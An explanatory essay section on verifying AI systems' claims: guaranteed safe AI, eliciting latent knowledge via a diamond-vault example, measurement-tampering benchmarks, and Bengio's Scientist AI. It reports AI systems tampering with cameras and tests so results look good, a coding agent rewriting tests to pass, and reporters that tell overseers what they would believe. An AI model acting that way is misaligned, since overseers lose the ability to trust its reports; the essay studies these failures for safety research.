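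An apple in a fridge stays there while the agent checks the microwave, but a pedestrian may move as soon as the car has located her, so a verified fact about her soon becomes an assumption. A car also has little time to look again, though it can gain some by slowing down. On a dry road, it needs 12 metres to stop from 12 metres per second, but only 3 metres from 6 metres per second.

### Guaranteed safe AI

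Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose replacing spot checks of individual claims with a proof about what an AI system will do. Their approach uses a world model to describe how the system's actions affect its surroundings and a safety specification to define which effects are acceptable. If the world model is right, a verifier can then prove that the system meets the specification, or at least put an upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

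Each part can be weaker or stronger:

| Part | Weak version | Strong version | For the car at the crosswalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | A model of causes and probabilities that experts have fully audited | How the car brakes and how pedestrians may move |
| Safety specification | People's judgement of each case | Formal rules that people have written or audited | Never reach a place that a person occupies |
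| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure | Proof that every approved trajectory leaves room to stop |

The proposal requires a world model that can predict what an action will do, but it doesn't require anyone to understand why the AI system chose that action. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a guarantee can hold even if the system "remains uninterpretable", because the proof concerns the system's outputs and their effects. This is the most ambitious version of the argument at the start of this section.

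One example in the proposal is a self-driving car. The specification would be a ranked set of rules, and the world model would include the car's own parts, other road users and the weather. While the car drives, monitors would check that the assumptions in the world model still hold. If an assumption were about to fail, a backup system with a smaller set of safety rules would take over.

People are the hardest part to model. Instead of predicting what a pedestrian will do, the world model can list everything she might do, and the verifier can require the plan to be safe in every case. Suppose she is standing at the kerb and could be in the lane half a second after she starts to move. For the car to be safe whenever she moves, it must always be able either to stop before reaching her or to get past before she enters the lane. At speed $v$ and braking rate $b$, and ignoring the car's length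 and any delay in braking, this requires

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} \le 0.5\,v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v \le b$$

where $v$ is in metres per second and $b$ in metres per second squared. On a dry road with $b = 6$, the car may pass her at no more than 6 metres per second, about 22 kilometres an hour and half its present speed. On the wet road, where $b = 4$, the limit is about 14 kilometres an hour. The guarantee does not depend on guessing her intentions, but a car that followed this rule would crawl along every busy pavement.

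### A proof is only as good as its world model

The obvious objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world may be too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If a proof covers $n$ steps and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, the system will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least

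$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

At ten steps per second, a minute of driving has 600 steps. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the guarantee for that minute is only 55%. A 99% guarantee requires an $\epsilon$ of about one in 60,000. If the steps were independent, five hours of driving without an error would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that $\epsilon$ is that low. But five hours on dry roads would be no evidence about an icy morning, so the reply is correct only for conditions in which someone has measured the error.

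Their second reply is that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that work, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This may be true of a system that sets out to take control. It applies less well to ordinary accidents, since a self-driving car can kill someone because its model of the road is poor. Even if an AI system has an accurate model, people may not have one they can audit.

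The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. For example, a million safe miles of test driving are good evidence only if other drivers keep behaving as they did during the test. This reply is the best of the three, because people can test an assumption once someone has written it down. But an explicit model can still contain false assumptions or leave something out.

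Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can formally define safety for a whole car even when they cannot define what it means for its vision system to detect an object correctly. A proof can therefore show that the car will stop for any pedestrian its sensors report, but a state claim such as "the crosswalk is empty" still rests on testing.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) tries to make world models easier to check by writing them as programs that people can read. A checker can then test whether the rules are coherent instead of inferring this from a network's predictions. The paper warns that running such worlds is safe "only if the worlds do not lie", and a program with coherent rules can still describe the wrong world.

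Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that agents keep measuring the gap between their world model and the real world as they learn. In his example, a delivery robot has trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor and finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its world model predicts the shortcut is safe, because the robot has never met the forklifts that drive there. A verifier that relied on the model alone would approve the route. Delgrange wants the verifier to also track where the model has enough data, so that it would mark the shortcut as uncertified. His paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes turning learned dynamics into verifiable predictions as an open engineering problem.

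Marking a route as uncertified is useful only if the system can determine what to do next. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that a car must detect when conditions no longer match those in which engineers validated it, and must also determine how the change affects safety. On the wet road, for example, the car cannot stop within 16 metres when travelling at 12 metres per second, but it can just do so at 11.3, so slowing slightly is enough if the car does so before the pedestrian appears.

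## What if no data can settle a claim?

Checking a claim requires a record that the system's own actions have not distorted. A laser scanner can confirm that a pedestrian is in the crosswalk because the car can change the scanner's reading only by changing its real distance from the pedestrian. But a capable system might find actions that make every instrument show a good result whether or not the result is good, and the ground data would then confirm its false claims.

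*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's locks, doors and other devices. Its main part is a predictor, which takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera will record next. People rate some of these predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted video the model rates highest.

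Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop a thief at the door, while another might let the thief replace the diamond with a fake, or feed the camera an old picture. In each case the video appears to show the diamond on its pedestal, so people give the video a high rating.

To predict the video correctly when someone has tampered with the camera, the predictor has to account for the tampering. Its computation must therefore contain, somewhere, the information that the diamond is gone, although its output never shows this. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a system to report such information. Christiano and colleagues support adding independent sensors but doubt that sensors will be enough against a system that searches for plans to defeat them.

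### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on simple scenes, where people are sure of the answer, and then use it on complicated ones.

This training could produce one of two kinds of reporter. A direct translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's internal representation and puts it into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

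| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| The thief tapes a photograph over the lens, with its edges visible | Badly placed photograph | No | No | No |
| The thief alters the video perfectly | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes, wrongly |

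Write $h(x)$ for the label a person gives to scene $x$, and $r(x)$ for the reporter's answer. Training minimises the total mismatch $\ell$ between them:

$$L(r) = \sum_i \ell\big(r(x_i),\, h(x_i)\big)$$

The human simulator matches $h$ in every scene, and the direct translator matches it wherever people are right. If the training set contains only scenes that people label correctly, such as the first three rows, both reporters have the same loss, and adding more such scenes cannot separate them. If people make predictable mistakes in one label out of 100, the human simulator can match all 100 labels and the direct translator only 99, so training favours the wrong reporter.

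Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this argument into a theorem. They call an answer $y$ about a hidden quantity $Y$ honest if the agent's own model of the world, $A$, makes it the most probable answer given what the agent observes:

$$\Pr_A(Y=y \mid \text{observations}) \;\ge\; \Pr_A(Y=\hat{y} \mid \text{observations}) \quad\text{for every } \hat{y}$$

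An honest agent can thus be mistaken. Suppose the people or programs that grade the answers make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method doesn't favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that simulates the graders. If the graders make learnable mistakes during training, every optimal agent simulates the graders.

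The theorem shows that perfect answers in training cannot guarantee honest ones later. But it is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because real training is more likely to produce some solutions than others, and developers can examine the network as well as its answers. The proof also doesn't establish how often the bad reporter would appear.

### Two remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test each idea by looking for a case in which it would fail. The case can be unlikely as long as it is possible, so an idea that fails this test might still work in practice.

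One remedy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scene. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that someone could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and misses it. A reporter that simulates this observer then gets the answer wrong, unlike the direct translator.

Training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws. Its answers would match all of the operators' labels. If the vault's AI system later exploited a property of transistors that nobody knew about, this reporter would still answer that the diamond was safe. AI assistants could teach the operators more physics, but the same failure would recur wherever the predictor had learned something that people had not.

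As a second remedy, developers could penalise reporters that rely on results the predictor computes late. The human simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last, but the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has inferred that the thief took the diamond.

This fails if a thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond permanently, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will steal it is not yet settled. A dishonest reporter can answer "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. The penalty then favours this reporter, because it can answer earlier than the direct translator.

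In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the report, invited other remedies. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One prize-winning idea was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly. If a thief puts a screen in front of the camera slightly faster on each attempt, the movement eventually fits between two frames. The human simulator's answer then flips from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing in the room has changed. However, a predictor might represent the world as a list of sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny internal change that greatly alters the meaning. A direct translator's answers would then change abruptly too.

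### When someone alters the measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of the problem that researchers could test on the models of the time. Measurement tampering means manipulating several measurements so that they indicate success when the real outcome is failure. A coding agent does this if it rewrites the tests so that they pass.

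One of their four data sets represents the vault as short Python programs. A vault object contains a diamond, and pieces of code labelled "protector" and "robber" act on it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, all three measurements are positive even though the robber has removed the diamond, because a rock of the same hardness remains and other code has overwritten the functions that report shine and description.

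The training set had 5,000 trusted programs, whose actions could not fake the measurements, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% were real successes and 10% were fakes, but the training set did not label which were which. The detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake, so guessing scores 0.5.

The most useful idea was to learn from failed tampering. If the hardness reading is right but the shine reading is wrong, something has probably interfered. One technique trained a probe to tell such mixed cases from trusted ones, in the hope that it would also detect complete tampering. This and three other techniques beat simple baselines on the vault programs. On stories about an AI system that fakes its profits, the probe did best but was still far from perfect. On the most realistic data, programs that pass their tests despite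 being wrong, no technique came much closer than the baselines to a detector trained on the true answers.

That last failure may be weak evidence about tampering, since the model was also poor at predicting which tests would pass and may never have determined whether the programs were correct. The researchers also wrote the tampering by hand. Their best technique relied on failed tampering attempts, and a system that had learned to tamper well would leave few of them.

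In 2024, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 12 data sets to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Probes on the middle layers could usually recover the right answer even when the model's output was wrong. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, measured by how well true answers could be ranked above false ones. If that measure were 0.5 in untruthful contexts and 1 in truthful ones, the probe would score about 0.95. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it recovered 75% of the gap.

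### Elicitation in 2025 and 2026

Falsehoods that researchers plant for an experiment may be unusually easy to find. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore used models whose developers trained them to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Two Qwen3 models often gave false answers about these topics but sometimes gave true ones, so they had the information. The test had 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that good answers could mention.

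Three methods produced true answers most reliably: letting the model continue plain text outside its usual chat format, showing it examples of truthful answers, and fine-tuning it to be honest about unrelated matters. Asking the censored model to judge its own answers detected false ones nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. No method eliminated false answers.

These results are good evidence that training a model to suppress a fact doesn't remove it from the model, but weaker evidence about the vault, because people already knew the facts. One successful prompt was a transcript in which an "Unbiased AI" corrects a censored one, and the model wrote the correction. A model can write such a correction by imitating a well-informed writer, as a good human simulator would.

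Other researchers have tried to elicit answers without labels for the hard questions. Some train on easy questions and hope the result carries over to hard ones. Others use no labels and look for a pattern that truth should produce, such as a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation have opposite values. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that other properties also have this pattern.

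In one experiment, a model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen one. The methods did worse because they partly picked up the character's opinion. On politicians' claims, most methods separated left from right even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. The researchers also tested two other challenges, training sets with few or no malicious examples and questions of political value that have no correct answer. No method handled any of the three challenges reliably, and combining methods helped only in part. The maths result is a small version of the human simulator, since what somebody believes was easier to find in the network than what is true.

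*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that a probe trained to detect truth in one kind of task generally fails on others. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes transferred well between simple factual tasks but poorly to harder ones, with all five prompts tested. This is discouraging because elicitation matters most for questions too hard for people to label.

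*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of oversight and telling it each time how good the oversight is. At deployment, a user would ask for the answer suited to an ideal evaluator. The model would have to extrapolate beyond the best evaluator used in training, and it could naturally extrapolate to a very thorough person who still doesn't know about the transistors.

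### Scientist AI

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a way to get trustworthy answers from a system even if it doesn't report all the information it has learned. Like the laws of physics, which describe where a planet will go, his Scientist AI would predict what is true but have no goals of its own.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a system whose training data would separate facts from reports, a step they call contextualization. If a website states that the Earth is flat, the developers would train on "someone wrote that the Earth is flat", which is true, instead of "the Earth is flat". Only statements the developers were sure of, such as proven theorems, would appear in the form "X is true". After training, users would ask questions in this factual form to get the system's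 own estimate instead of an imitation of what people write. The system is divided into a generator, which proposes hypotheses and explanations, and an estimator, which estimates how probable they are and is the only part that has to be neutral.

Bengio's argument about ELK starts from a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". Its training examples are all certain, so with enough data and computing power it should learn to answer "true" only when a statement follows from what it has been given. It may still answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out, and Bengio leaves that part of ELK unsolved. But he argues that people could trust its confident answers, and that this is enough for safety.

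Most questions about harm have uncertain answers, so one approach is to rewrite them as statements about probability. The vault's owner would ask whether "the chance of losing the diamond under this plan is below 1%" is true. The vault carries out the plan if the answer is "true" and rejects it if the answer is "false" or "unknown".

Whether this would catch the perfect camera trick depends on what the system learns "true" to mean. A video of a diamond doesn't prove that there is a diamond, so under a strict standard the right answer is "unknown", and the vault is safe. If the training data also mark as true claims that people merely felt sure about, the system could learn that "true" means "a person would be sure", and confidently approve the theft. A strict standard avoids this but leaves few training examples. Bengio's remedy is to let the system use "X is true" as a possible explanation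 of why someone wrote X. This would extend the factual form to many unlabelled claims, where no label keeps its meaning fixed.

Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Bengio's Scientist AI. Their theorem does not quite cover his proposal, because their agents must always give a value, while Scientist AI can answer "unknown". The theorem does support the worry about confident answers, since even perfect training labels would not guarantee that "true" keeps its meaning outside training. Bengio's own guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data and computing power, and gives no error rate for a real system.

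He also argues that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals by accident. He compares this to winning at Go by playing random moves. If one move in 100 is good and a game takes 100 moves, the chance of winning is $0.01^{100} = 10^{-200}$, so it takes about 664 bits to specify a winning sequence. Predictors that skilfully pursue a goal are similarly rare. But networks that can write English are also extremely rare among random networks, and training finds them easily because it rewards them. The argument therefore depends on training never rewarding goals.

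Fornasiere and colleagues would keep any information about the effects of the estimator's predictions out of its training. A forecast can change what it forecasts, as when predicting a bank's failure starts a run on the bank. They would therefore ask for the probability of an event if the estimator were to give a particular answer. They acknowledge that judging such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem.

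LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, says the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. When an audience member asked which part might be hardest, Bengio said he could not rule out that the meanings of the system's statements would drift. Another audience member worried that attackers could plant false statements in the data. Bengio replied that the system would record only that a website contained the text, but that developers would have to secure the labeling process.

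### When the model has no word for it

Even a perfectly honest system can answer a question only if its model of the world contains something that corresponds to the question's terms. Christiano and colleagues call this failure an ontology mismatch. A person might think of a diamond as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag", while the predictor records what occupies each point in space. Translating between these is easy, because a program can search the points for a diamond. It is much harder if the predictor has no concept of solid objects, or forecasts what a society will do without representing what any individual wants. The Alignment Research Center's later summary, *ARC's first technical report*, describes mapping between the person's and the predictor's models of the world as the core difficulty.

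The mismatch also makes training more likely to produce the human simulator. A simulator only needs a model of how people think, which stays the same size however complex the predictor becomes. A direct translator may need a longer and longer dictionary, so a penalty on complexity could eventually favour the simulator.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives a mild example of this problem. In one task, the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model can interpret the word "sun", but it had no basis for connecting the word with quality, and the method did no better than chance. Honesty would not have helped, because the question did not specify what the researchers meant by "better".

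Friedl and colleagues set the problem aside by assuming that people and the agent use the same variables. They ask what an honest answer would be if a variable matches nothing in the agent's model. Bengio relies on language to provide the match, since the system would learn each word from its use in many contexts. This is plausible for "diamond" and "pedestrian", which people use constantly and can point to. It is least certain for concepts that a future system invents, because no human text uses them.

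### What can be checked, and how

Each type of claim can range from easy to impossible to check, depending on what evidence reaches the checker.

| Type of claim | Ground data can test it | Only indirect evidence exists | Nothing available can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State claim | An untouched instrument records the fact, such as a pedestrian in the crosswalk | The fact leaves traces, such as a fake screen that later tears | The plan has removed every trace that people know how to find |
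| Assumption | Someone measures it or waits, as with "she keeps walking" | It concerns something hidden, such as another driver's intention | Nothing that happens depends on whether it was true |
| Predicted consequence | The system takes the action and an untouched instrument records the result | The system takes another action, so a simulator has to supply the answer | The result lies beyond any simulator's tested range, or the action corrupts the record of it |

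Predicted consequences are usually the easiest of the three to check, but in the vault they are the most misleading. The prediction "the camera will show a diamond" comes true every time, so checking it doesn't show whether the diamond is there.

Indirect evidence can be very strong when nobody has arranged it. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Friedl and colleagues recount that when Johann Galle looked for the planet in 1846, he found it within about one degree of the calculated position. A checker can test an AI system's claim the same way, by working out what else would be true if the claim were true and looking for it. But a system that searches for plans with good-looking results will tend to select ones whose telltale effects are missing, so the absence of such effects is much weaker evidence that the diamond is safe.
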